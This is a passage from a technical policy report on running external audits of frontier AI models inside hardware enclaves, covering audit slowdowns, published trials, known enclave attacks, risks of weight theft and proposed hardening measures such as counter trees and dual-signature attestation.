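This is the only trial of the four discussed here in which the auditor looked inside the model. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so a leak would not have harmed its developer. The H200 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, whose unencrypted links between GPUs would have been a weakness if the model had been secret.

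### Why reading activations was so slow

The enclave made the white-box test 33 to 38% slower, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma. They work for Tinfoil, which has an interest in showing that such audits are practical, but their breakdown of the delay is detailed enough to be useful.

When a model writes an answer, the CPU has to send the GPU hundreds of small commands for every token (a word or piece of a word). Sending them one at a time is wasteful, so vLLM, the software that ran the model, normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single command per token. NVIDIA calls these recordings CUDA Graphs.

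The vllm-lens tool attaches short pieces of Python code to the model's layers to copy out the activations as each layer runs. A replayed recording runs entirely on the GPU and skips this code, so an auditor who wants the activations has to turn the recordings off. The CPU then goes back to sending every command separately.

In an enclave, this is especially costly. The GPU calculates at full speed in confidential mode, but each message between it and the CPU takes longer because of the encryption and the staging buffers. The breakdown compares the same task with and without an enclave:

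| Set-up | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings on, activations not captured | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recordings off, activations not captured | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Recordings off, activations captured | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times in seconds seem to come from a second model that McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name. The slowdown for GLM-5.1 was 33.4%, at the bottom of the published range.

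Capturing activations accounts for about five percentage points of the 38.3%. The rest appears whenever the recordings are off, even if vLLM runs without the tool. The enclave added about 0.05 seconds with the recordings on and 0.53 seconds with them off.

The percentages leave out the larger slowdown from turning off the recordings, which made the model about 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. The white-box test inside an enclave took almost five times as long as ordinary use of the model outside one, and most of that delay came from the tool's design. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest changing the tool so that vLLM turns off recordings only for the layers the auditor is examining.

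Pour Demain and OpenMined have used the lower figure in public. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the invitation to an event they held in Brussels in November, gives the overhead at frontier scale as 5 to 7% extra inference time. That figure is fair for an audit that only sends prompts, but an auditor who wants to read activations should expect the higher one until someone improves the tool.

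### How much would an enclave slow fine-tuning?

None of the trials included fine-tuning, but Tinfoil has measured its speed separately. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, fine-tuned two open models with and without enclave protection. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. They reported the loss in throughput, converted here to extra time so that the figures are comparable with those for GLM-5.1:

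| Model | GPUs | Method | Loss of throughput | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

In the worst case, a two-week job would take about three weeks. LoRA slows down more because the GPU does less calculation at each step while the CPU sends it almost as many commands, so the delays take up a larger share of the time.

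These losses are about twice the 10 to 13% that Asad and Grunseid measured for training on B200 GPUs. Verma and Drean ran each training test only once in each mode, so their figures may be imprecise. The software could also explain some of the difference, because Verma and Drean found that it greatly affected the slowdown when a model answered prompts on the newer B300. Software adapted to confidential mode wrote each token as little as 1% more slowly, while standard vLLM was about 30% slower when handling many requests at once and over 100% slower with few. An auditor can therefore save a lot of time by sending prompts in large batches.

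Verma and Drean also describe the GPU's own memory as unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. Other papers describe Blackwell's memory as encrypted, and this disagreement is another reason for a developer to ask NVIDIA directly.

### A research prototype that publishes its results

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built their Attestable Audits prototype to solve a different problem, which is that a company could pass an audit with one model and then offer the public another. In their design, the enclave publishes a signed record of the audit in a public log. The company later runs the model for customers in another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Customers can then confirm that they are using the audited model.

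One audit was tested on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The test used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising text and toxic conversations. The auditor's code had no access to the model's internals.

Amazon's enclaves ran only on CPUs and had limited memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original on a GPU. The enclave doesn't seem to have caused this drop, because the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on similar machines without one. But an audit of a compressed model may miss something in the full version. The researchers' design includes a signed record proving that the compressed model was made from the full one, but this doesn't prove that the two behave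 alike.

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, only 10% fewer than the same number of CPU cores without an enclave. A GPU produced 202 tokens per second. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that is for a CPU without an enclave. GPU enclaves remove most of the extra cost, so these prices are a poor guide to what an audit would cost now.

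Amazon both designs the enclave technology and runs the cloud, so the usual argument that an attack would require the host and the hardware maker to collude doesn't apply. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to trust Amazon, and say their protocol could also run on Intel's or AMD's enclaves.

### What no audit has tried

Four conditions would have to come together in an audit that put a frontier developer's weights at serious risk. No trial has met more than two of them:

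| Trial | Were the weights secret? | Did someone other than the developer control the hardware? | Could the auditor read internals? | Could the auditor fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and UK institute (2024) | No | Yes, Microsoft | No | No |
| Attestable Audits (2025) | No | Yes, Amazon | No | No |
| Google DeepMind and partners (2026) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pour Demain (2026) | No | Yes, Tinfoil's service | Yes | No |

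**No published trial has let an outside auditor fine-tune a flagship model's secret weights on hardware that its developer doesn't control.** In the closest example, which wasn't an audit, Verma and Drean say they worked with a company called Workshop Labs to fine-tune Kimi K2-Thinking, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in enclaves that spanned several Hopper GPUs. This suggests the software can handle fine-tuning a large model. But Moonshot had already published the weights, so nobody had a reason to steal them.

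The trials were also demonstrations run by cooperative partners. None of the published accounts describes an attempt to break into the enclave during the audit, so the trials' success shows that the process works but is almost no evidence of how well it would withstand a hostile host.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, let independent testers attack the servers while they do real work, and publish the results. The testers would try to disprove claims about where the servers are, what they are being used for, and which model they have loaded. An attack on the claim about the model would test attestation, which a developer relies on when it releases the key to its weights. The first round does not include a claim that the weights stay secret after the key is released.

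## Do the attacks justify refusing auditors, given the alternatives?

Whether the many successful attacks on enclaves justify a developer's refusal of an enclave audit depends on where the audit would run and what the developer would offer instead. Even a flawed enclave is safer than handing over the weights under a contract, but sending the weights to someone else's enclave is riskier than keeping them on the developer's own servers.

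### "Enclaves keep breaking"

ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, warns against relying on enclaves in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The paper concludes that they can't protect data from a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and notes that attackers have regularly got around the protections over the past ten years. None of the Intel, AMD or Arm products it covers has been evaluated under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products.

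ANSSI still advises customers to turn enclaves on, because they make it harder for malware on the host or other customers of the same cloud to read memory. It objects to depending on an enclave when the host may be hostile. In that case, it tells users to switch to a provider they trust or to use dedicated hardware in a building with controlled access.

A developer that hosts an audit in its own data centre is already following this advice. The auditor then depends on a host it may not trust, so the warning gives the auditor more reason to hesitate than it gives the developer. If the auditor hosts the audit, the warning applies directly to the developer's weights.

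The published attacks give a developer little reason to refuse an auditor who sends code to its data centre, because almost all attacks on CPU enclaves need control of the host, which the auditor doesn't have. Running the auditor's code next to the weights is still a problem, but it would be one even if the enclave had no flaws.

The number of broken enclaves also means little without a comparison, because the ordinary software that protects weights has vulnerabilities too. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) counts 21 high-severity vulnerabilities over nine years in OpenSSL, which many servers use to encrypt internet traffic. Companies patch OpenSSL and keep using it. Gloria Z similarly argues that complex systems inevitably have bugs, so a large number of them doesn't prove that the whole enclave approach is broken. This is a good answer to attacks that firmware can fix,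 but not to TEE.fail or DDRop, which exploit weaknesses that no firmware update has removed.

### "Stolen weights can't be recalled"

A patch protects future audits but can't undo a leak of weights during an earlier one. RAND cites permanent leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. At least one of those models was among the best available when it leaked.

An audit could start and finish before a reported flaw is fixed. AMD released its StackWarp patch 16 weeks after researchers reported the problem. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). An audit of that length could have taken place entirely within those 16 weeks, while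 only a few people knew about the flaw and every attestation check still passed.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a longer-lasting danger, in which an attacker steals the encrypted weights and keeps them until a way to decrypt them appears, such as a quantum computer or a later break-in at the key server. In an outside audit, the developer puts the encrypted file on the host's disks, so the host doesn't need to steal it. The host can promise to delete it afterwards, but the developer can't verify that no copy remains.

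The usual reply is that a developer already has to decrypt the weights on its serving hardware all year to answer customers. A theft there would be just as irreversible, and that hardware also has flaws before patches for them exist.

This reply is particularly effective against a developer that serves its model on rented cloud servers. The cloud company's technicians can already reach those servers, which hold the weights. If the developer accepts that risk without an enclave, it can't consistently refuse an enclave audit in the same building on the grounds that a technician might fit an interposer.

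The reply is much weaker if the audit would run somewhere less secure. RAND warns that an additional, less secure copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive protection, and recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. A copy on a server in an auditor's office would be the kind RAND warns about.

An example with invented numbers shows how location and enclave quality combine. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of gaining control of an audit machine in the developer's data centre and a 20% chance of controlling one at an outside site. Suppose also that the enclave fails half the time against someone with that control:

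| Where the audit runs | Chance of theft without an enclave | Chance of theft with an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's data centre | 2% | 1% |
| Outside site | 20% | 10% |

The enclave halves the risk in both places, but the outside site with an enclave is still five times as risky as the developer's data centre without one.

**The enclave reduces risk only if the developer would have put the weights in the same place without it.** If the developer sends its weights to an outside site only because the enclave is available, the risk from that extra copy rises from zero to 10%. Much of the disagreement about enclaves comes from people comparing them with different alternatives.

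### "Frontier weights attract states"

Enclave makers designed their products with commercial attackers in mind. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to make an attack by the machine's operator no longer "economically or logically viable." That is a modest goal for protecting a frontier model. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The parts for the DDRop attack cost $159. Even after paying for months of expert work, a thief could gain far more than the attack cost.

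The chip makers don't claim to stop such an attacker. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its confidential computing doesn't protect against physical attacks, side channels, or a compromised administrator of the service that releases the keys. This exclusion is broader than the one in the H100 study, which described only sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

Gloria Z, who wrote her essay during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what would happen if countries used enclaves to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. She judges today's enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" in that setting and describes extracting keys from the memory bus as relatively easy for a state. Her essay is about monitoring how countries use AI, not protecting weights from auditors. But a developer would face the same kind of attacker, with unlimited time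 alone with the hardware, if a hostile state controlled the audit site.

State attackers also threaten the developer's own servers. RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, and the highest should plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach that level, and some of the experts it interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder such states. Refusing every audit would therefore still leave the weights vulnerable to a determined state.

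Giving that state an easier target would still be unwise. A spy attacking an audit at a well-guarded developer needs access to a building the developer has already tried to secure against espionage. A small audit organisation is unlikely to have comparable guards, staff vetting or experience with intelligence agencies. The threat from states is a strong reason to refuse to send weights to such an organisation, but a weak reason to turn away its staff or its code.

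### "AI will find the next flaw first"

AI tools can search for flaws in enclaves faster than people can, so the next serious flaw may appear sooner than past experience suggests. Gloria Z accepts that AI's hacking abilities raise the standard enclaves have to meet, but argues that these abilities also speed up repairs.

The two effects don't necessarily cancel out, and in the short term faster discovery probably helps attackers more. An attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, but a chip maker has to write a fix, test it on several generations of processor and send it to server manufacturers, and then each host has to install it. AI may shorten the first two steps, but it can't make a host install an update. It also can't repair the memory encryption in chips already in use, though it might shorten the months of expert work behind a physical attack.

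This makes outside hosting less attractive. It is a weaker reason to refuse an audit in the developer's own data centre, because the same AI tools can look for flaws in the ordinary software that guards the developer's serving machines. An enclave behind those defences becomes more useful if they become less reliable.

### What RAND recommends, and on what conditions

Supporters of enclaves can cite RAND, which lists confidential computing, "when available," among the measures for its fourth security level. That level should withstand most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups.

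The recommendation had wide support among the 32 experts RAND interviewed, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. Many of them independently named confidential computing as an important next step, and others agreed, even though the experts disagreed about much of what the top two levels require, such as how many people should have access to the weights and whether to limit the rate of output. RAND called confidential computing a major improvement that was feasible in the near term, though not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

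RAND was not recommending that developers send weights to auditors. It wants the enclave to sit inside a data centre that already has strong guarding, a ban on devices near the machines and hardware limits on output. The enclave would contribute to the four independent layers of security that the fourth level requires. RAND also attaches three conditions, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise:

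| RAND's condition | Would an enclave audit meet it today? |
|---|---|
| The enclave has protections against physical attacks | No, because published attacks defeat both Intel's and AMD's current server enclaves |
| The enclave generates and stores the key to the weights | Not in the audit described earlier, where a separate key server holds the key |
| The parties specify, audit and sign the code in advance, and it uses the weights only as the AI workload requires | Probably, if the auditor only sends prompts, but less clearly for a white-box audit |

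The failure on physical attacks matters most. RAND published its report before BadRAM, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop showed how cheaply someone could attack server memory. Companies now use enclaves in production, so the technology has matured in that sense, but neither Intel nor AMD sells one with the physical protection that RAND asked for. **RAND's report therefore supports adding an enclave to a data centre the developer already trusts. It doesn't show that today's enclaves can make an untrusted building safe.**

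The condition about keys is less important in an audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret it as requiring the key server to run inside the enclave, so that nobody, including the developer's own staff, can take the key. They say this is hard to build on some current products because the enclave has no permanent place to store its secrets. In an audit, the developer usually has another copy of the weights, so moving the key server would do little to protect the weights from the auditor.

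These two works are not independent, because Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, is chief executive of Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular). ANSSI's paper is a better check on RAND's conclusion because ANSSI is a government agency that doesn't sell AI security services. The paper similarly concludes that enclaves are a worthwhile extra defence when the user trusts the hardware's owner.

### What the developer could offer instead

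Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice would find it difficult to refuse all outside access. Signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access," including to a model's internals where appropriate, according to a report by Hurel and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The code doesn't define exactly what "sufficient access" means, so developers can still choose the form of access.

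| Form of access | Where the weights are | Main remaining risk to the model | What an enclave would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Developer's servers | Someone trains a copy on the model's answers | Little for the weights, but it could hide the auditor's tests from the developer |
| Supervised work on the developer's premises | Developer's servers | The auditor's code or an insider copies the weights | It would add a barrier against insiders and intruders |
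| Contract alone, with the weights handed over | Auditor's servers | Anyone with access to the file copies it | It would remove the readable file, but leave the attacks open to a host |

#### API access

An API can offer more than ordinary prompting. Charnock and colleagues report that frontier companies have let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, adjust how a model's output is sampled, and see the probabilities of possible words. They call this grey-box access and consider it "clearly within reach" for evaluations today. Some white-box tools could also work through an API, with the developer's software taking the measurements and returning the results.

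API access still carries some risk. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium for prompting and high for reading a model's internals. They cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to train its own model on answers from OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. An enclave wouldn't prevent it, because the model's answers are meant to leave the enclave.

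An API's main weakness is that the developer decides what the auditor can measure. An auditor with a new technique has to wait for the developer to support it, and has to trust that the answers come from the right model. An enclave could help with the second problem by attesting to which model it runs. Adding an enclave on the developer's own machines would give the auditor no new way to steal the weights, so the attacks on enclaves are no reason for a developer to object.

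#### Supervised work on the developer's premises

Charnock and colleagues point out that companies in other industries handle sensitive inspections with document rooms, escorts, background checks and accounts that expire automatically. In an AI audit, the auditor could run white-box tests on the developer's machines while the developer's staff watched. The weights would stay behind the defences that already protect them from employees.

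This arrangement removes most of the risk from a hostile host, but it exposes other secrets. A second RAND report warns that algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods behind a model, can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen, and are harder to protect than weights. A visitor who spends four weeks in the building may learn more of them than a remote auditor whose code runs in an enclave. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally carry these insights from one to another.

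The developer's staff would also see the auditor's tests. An enclave on the same machines could hide the tests, but the developer would control the host, and ANSSI advises against relying on an enclave in that case.

#### Contracts alone

A contract gives the auditor a reason to be careful, but doesn't stop anyone from copying a file. Meta shared LLaMA only with approved researchers, and it still leaked. If a developer has already decided to share its weights, requiring the auditor to keep them in an enclave would almost always make theft harder. Instead of just a password, an attacker would need host privileges, a suitable flaw or physical equipment.

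For frontier weights, the choice is between two poor options. Charnock and colleagues say that developers can reduce the risks of white-box access by keeping the model's parameters on their own servers and having auditors work through an API or on site. Keeping the weights there would protect them from an outside host even if every enclave on the market failed.

### Reasons that have little to do with broken enclaves

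Hurel and colleagues describe developers' concerns mainly second-hand, from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier companies. The main concerns are leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering with the model. They also cite a British government paper that attributes poor access to commercial sensitivity, security and privacy risks, and a lack of established practices. Neither Hurel and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues report a developer refusing an audit because of attacks on enclaves, though developers may have reasons they don't publish.

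The RUSI report rejects "a blanket restriction" on access and recommends matching safeguards to the risk. Google helped to fund the work, so the report is unlikely to be biased against developers. It lists enclaves among the safeguards against model theft and makes developers responsible for providing them. The report doesn't cover evaluations by government regulators, so its risk ratings may not apply to those.

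Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs is the clearest statement by a frontier developer in this debate. It lists side channels, physical access, GPU flaws and stolen attestation keys as risks of enclave hardware, and recommends quick patching, security reviews and several layers of defence. It also presents enclaves as a way to run models on other companies' machines without sharing the weights, which makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that enclaves are useless. But the paper covers only running a model, so Anthropic could accept all of it and still object to white-box tests or fine-tuning on an outside server.

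Trade secrets can be a better reason than weight theft for refusing an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the program inside an enclave can't contain secrets, because others can take the image apart, and that all the parties should be able to inspect its source code. A developer may have spent years making that software fast. This problem came up in Google's trial, where Google kept some of its own operations closed to the evaluators. An API exposes none of this code, so this concern is a reason to offer an API instead of an enclave, but not to refuse the audit altogether.

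**Cost** is a real obstacle, but a developer shouldn't present it as a security problem. Staff have to set up the safeguards, supervise the auditor and answer questions while the company is trying to release a model. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week with it. Enclaves add to the work because, according to ANSSI, few mature tools connect attestation to key release, and building a complete system takes deep expertise. A large developer can pay for this if it considers the audit worthwhile.

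**Jurisdiction** is harder to solve with money or better software. ANSSI says that enclaves don't protect against attackers who can coerce chip makers, and that enclaves alone don't satisfy the section of SecNumCloud, its security standard for cloud companies, that covers protection from non-European laws (section 19.6). A developer could reasonably refuse to send weights to a country whose government might seize the server or compel its operator to help. It could still let an auditor from that country run approved tests in the developer's own country, where the foreign government would have no legal power over the building.

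## What hardening would make enclaves acceptable for frontier weights?

A developer can already defend against most attacks that use only the host's software. Physical attacks are harder to stop, because a complete fix needs memory encryption that current server chips don't have. Until chips have it, the developer has to keep attackers away from the machine and release the key to the weights only to that machine.

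### What a developer can do now

#### Use a guarded machine with no other customers

Renting the whole server keeps out other customers, though not the host's own programs. It costs more than renting part of one, but a frontier model would probably use all the server's GPUs anyway.

Guards, locked cages and cameras make it harder to fit an interposer. Gloria Z accepts cages and cameras as a deterrent in ordinary commercial settings, but not when a state controls the building. Guarding has to start before the audit, because DDRop needs only one short visit. The developer could send a technician to inspect the memory modules when the server arrives and then seal the case.

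The host can also divide up its staff's access at little cost. If nobody has both an administrator account and a key to the room, anyone attempting one of the published memory attacks has to recruit two people. This doesn't help if the host itself is dishonest.

#### Check which machine is asking for the key

Guarding a server doesn't help if the attestation report comes from a different machine. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) describes this weakness in WhatsApp's private AI system, whose attestation reports were not tied to Meta's own servers. Meta has since restricted which processors the system trusts and published the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs.

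Intel gives every server processor a unique number, which appears in the certificate for its provisioning key. Google publishes a registry of the numbers of processors in its cloud. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, explains that a verifier can take the number from a TDX quote and look it up in that registry. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a similar registry for Intel and AMD processors in facilities it has checked. Several members have to sign each entry, according to zkVerify (2025), a member itself.

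These checks take little effort and would stop forgeries made with keys from unlisted servers. They fail if the thief has a listed processor's key, and the company hosting the audit is well placed to steal one. An entry can also go out of date if someone moves or sells the server.

#### Update the firmware and turn off shared threads

Firmware and microcode updates fix known vulnerabilities such as RMPocalypse, Fabricked and StackWarp. The host has to install them, which usually means a restart, and the developer has to refuse the key to any machine with an older version. For BREAKFAST, AMD no longer publishes a value that would confirm the fix, so the developer's technician would have to check the firmware in person. Updates don't help against interposers or unreported flaws.

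Turning off SMT stops StackWarp even on an unpatched chip and removes leaks between threads that share a processor core. On SEV-SNP, the enclave's owner can set a policy that forbids SMT, debug mode and migration, and the attestation report includes this policy. The key server still has to check the policy. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's app did not enforce all the policy protections that AMD offers.

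Turning off SMT would probably slow an audit only slightly. The GPUs do most of the computation, and Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's software encrypts each GPU's traffic on only about one core at a time, so extra threads don't speed up the encryption.

Neither measure hides which parts of memory the enclave uses, so the software that receives and unlocks the weights has to use memory in the same pattern whatever the secret is. This makes the software somewhat slower.

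#### Keep the key server under the developer's control

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server disconnected except when an enclave needs the weights, and logging every use. They also warn against using one key to protect too many copies of a model. A developer could encrypt a new copy of the weights for each audit, connect the key server for the few minutes it takes to release the key, and then delete the key.

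If each audit uses a different key, a stolen key can't unlock the copies of the weights made for other audits. Keeping the key available for only a few minutes also gives an attacker less time to steal it. But a host that obtained the key in that time could still decrypt its copy of the encrypted weights years later, because the key can't expire the way a password can.

The main drawback is the engineering work. The developer has to write the checks on signatures, certificates, processor numbers, firmware versions and policies, and one mistake could release the key to the wrong machine.

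### Measuring, rebuilding and testing the software

All these checks depend on the measurement covering everything that affects how the enclave runs. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, which sells enclave services for AI, tries to ensure this. The measured start-up command commits the enclave to a particular configuration file. A small program runs first, enforces that configuration, checks the attached GPUs and adds the results to the signed report.

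This would stop an insider from secretly adding a dangerous setting, as was possible in WhatsApp's early design. It wouldn't stop hostile code that both parties had approved. It would also make the audit less flexible, because every changed setting produces a new measurement that both sides have to accept, and an auditor who is fine-tuning a model will want to change settings often. The parties could agree in advance that a few settings, such as the learning rate, may vary within fixed limits.

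Reproducible builds are also hard to achieve. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide a typical build into three steps, each of which has to give identical results every time: compiling the program, putting it in a container, and packaging the enclave image. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress but that full reproducibility remains difficult. If a build isn't reproducible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this takes more work.

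A smaller image makes either approach easier. Gloria Z recommends including only the operating system kernel, a start-up program and the application. That leaves out remote login, command shells and tools for installing software, all of which an attacker might use.

Independent testers can find mistakes that the designers missed. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on its WhatsApp review. Meta would have found many of the same problems earlier if it had tested what happened when components misbehaved or received malicious inputs. Testers also have to retest the system when its design changes. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the white paper describing the system, reached its third version in October 2026, 16 months after the first.

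### What NCC Group's review of Google covered

Private AI Compute is Google's system for running AI requests from phones on its own servers without letting its staff read them. Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine it in 2025. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) contains the full assessment. The consultants spent 21 days on the overall architecture, 20 on attestation and encryption, 44 on other components and 15 on the public summary. They reported 11 issues, three of them medium risk, four low risk and four informational.

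This is a better result than WhatsApp's, but the two reviews had different scopes. **Google's review excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform that the system's enclaves run on.** In an audit, that platform would have to protect the weights in the CPU enclave from a hostile host. Even if the review had included the platform, it might have missed StackWarp, which AMD had not yet publicly disclosed when the review ended.

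The consultants also depended on Google's cooperation. They lacked permission to check directly that a crashed program wouldn't save users' data, so Google crashed three programs while they watched over a shared screen. They only lightly reviewed more than 370 connections to other internal services. Google keeps a log of approved programs, but only people with access to its internal systems could use it to check what was running. Anderson and colleagues were unsure whether the log covered every configuration package with settings that affect security. Google says it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

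In Google's system, a phone encrypts data with a public key whose private half Google holds, and a central Google service called Borg Prime controls which servers may use that private key. The phone doesn't check the processor's attestation itself. The consultants concluded that this protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole, because Google could make Borg Prime approve a modified server. In an audit, the developer's key server should therefore verify the chip makers' signatures itself rather than rely on the host to check them.

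The consultants also examined an open-source Google library that checks attestation. One of its functions reported success if there was no successful attestation to check. That case shouldn't occur in normal use, but a bug elsewhere might cause it, so they recommended that the function report a failure instead. A key server with a similar flaw could release the weights to a machine that hadn't passed attestation.

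### What needs new products

#### Memory that detects old data

Server chips need two additions to resist interposers. The first is a counter that goes up with every write and forms part of the encryption, so the same value never produces the same ciphertext twice. This would stop the dictionary attacks used in WireTap and TEE.fail.

There are too many counters to fit inside the processor, so most have to go in ordinary memory. An active attacker could then put back an old counter along with the old data. The second addition, a tree of counters like the one in early SGX, prevents this. Each line of memory gets a check value:

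check value = MAC(key, address, ciphertext, counter)

MAC is a function that nobody can calculate without the key. In the earlier example, the number of results the auditor may still take out falls from 5 to 0. Suppose the counter for that line of memory rises from 12 to 13. An attacker who wants the 5 back has to get past several checks:

1. The attacker restores the old ciphertext and its check value. The processor recalculates the check value with counter 13, gets a different answer and stops.
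2. The attacker restores counter 12 as well. But the line that holds this counter has its own check value, which depends on a counter one level higher. That counter has also gone up.
3. The attacker restores that counter too, and so on up the tree. The top counter is inside the processor, where the attacker can't reach it.

This would also detect DDRop, because if the interposer drops a write, the old data stays in memory and no longer matches the counters.

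The tree takes up memory and time. Processors handle memory in lines of 64 bytes. If eight counters fit in each line, the first level of counters takes up one-eighth as much space as the data, the next level one-eighth of that, and so on:

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

Protecting 512 gigabytes would therefore take about 73 gigabytes of counters, plus space for the check values. The tree would have 11 levels, so in the worst case a single read would require 11 additional reads. A chip can cache recently used counters to make the average number of additional reads much lower, but programs that access scattered memory locations would still slow down.

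An audit could manage with a tree that covers less memory, because the GPU holds the weights during the tests, in memory sealed inside its own package. The CPU enclave mainly needs to protect its keys, page tables and software. A tree for 1 gigabyte would have eight levels and take up about 146 megabytes. The weights would still pass through less protected memory on their way to the GPU, but they are hard to read by matching ciphertexts against a dictionary of known values.

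Neither Intel nor AMD sells a server enclave with this protection today, so they would have to build it into a new generation of chips. In the meantime, a host can turn on TDX's cryptographic integrity setting, which blocks DDRop's debug-mode attack but not its forged measurement. Even a full tree would leave memory addresses visible, and it would not fix flaws that the host exploits through software.

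#### GPU reports tied to one virtual machine

NVIDIA could make each GPU report include the identity of the confidential virtual machine using the GPU. An impostor could then no longer pass off a report from a GPU in someone else's enclave as its own. The chip makers have started to define such a link, but developers can't yet rely on it. It would need hardware or firmware changes on both sides, though the extra check should add little overhead.

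The link would help less against a dishonest host, which has real GPUs of its own. The host could attach one to a fake enclave and get a report correctly stating that the GPU is attached to that enclave. The host would then control the software that loads the weights and could copy them. The developer would still have to verify the CPU's identity.

#### Attestation with two signatures

In an audit, Intel or AMD already signs for the CPU and NVIDIA signs for the GPU, but each signature covers only that company's own chip. Requiring two independent companies to sign for the same enclave would be safer, because a thief would need both companies' keys.

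*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest design so far, which combines the chip maker's signature with one from the data centre's owner. Many servers have a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records the software that starts on the machine. In this design, Intel's processor and a virtual TPM linked to the physical one each keep a record of the confidential virtual machine. Intel's attestation system signs the processor's record, and a key certified by the cloud company signs the virtual TPM's record. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the records match.

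This should stop an attacker from combining an Intel report from their own server with a TPM report from one of Google's. Rezabek and colleagues supported this with a mathematical proof and built a prototype on Google's cloud using TDX. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which measures an enclave's initial contents but has no equivalent of the registers TDX uses to record later changes.

The second signature helps only if the data centre's owner is honest. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. This assumption is reasonable for most data, but less so for frontier weights, especially if the cloud company builds competing models. Intel has also announced a feature called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes as a response to physical attacks.

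### Open security chips and formal proofs

A root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its identity and checks the first software to run. Outsiders can't properly inspect the roots of trust in current enclaves, but anyone can study Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open designs. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks.

An open design gives researchers a chance to find a flaw before it becomes permanent. BadFuse depended on start-up code that AMD can't change in Milan processors already sold, and outside reviewers might have caught the problem earlier. But an open root of trust doesn't improve memory encryption, and publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Chip makers would also have to adopt open designs in new server processors, so a developer should ask whether a processor uses one for enclave attestation.

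A manufacturer that installs a chip's secret key could keep a copy. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which could remove the need to install a key by deriving it from tiny differences between individual chips.

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every possible state of a system, or of a simplified model of it. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, applied it to AMD SEV, including SEV-SNP. Das works at AMD, and the other two are at the University of Florida.

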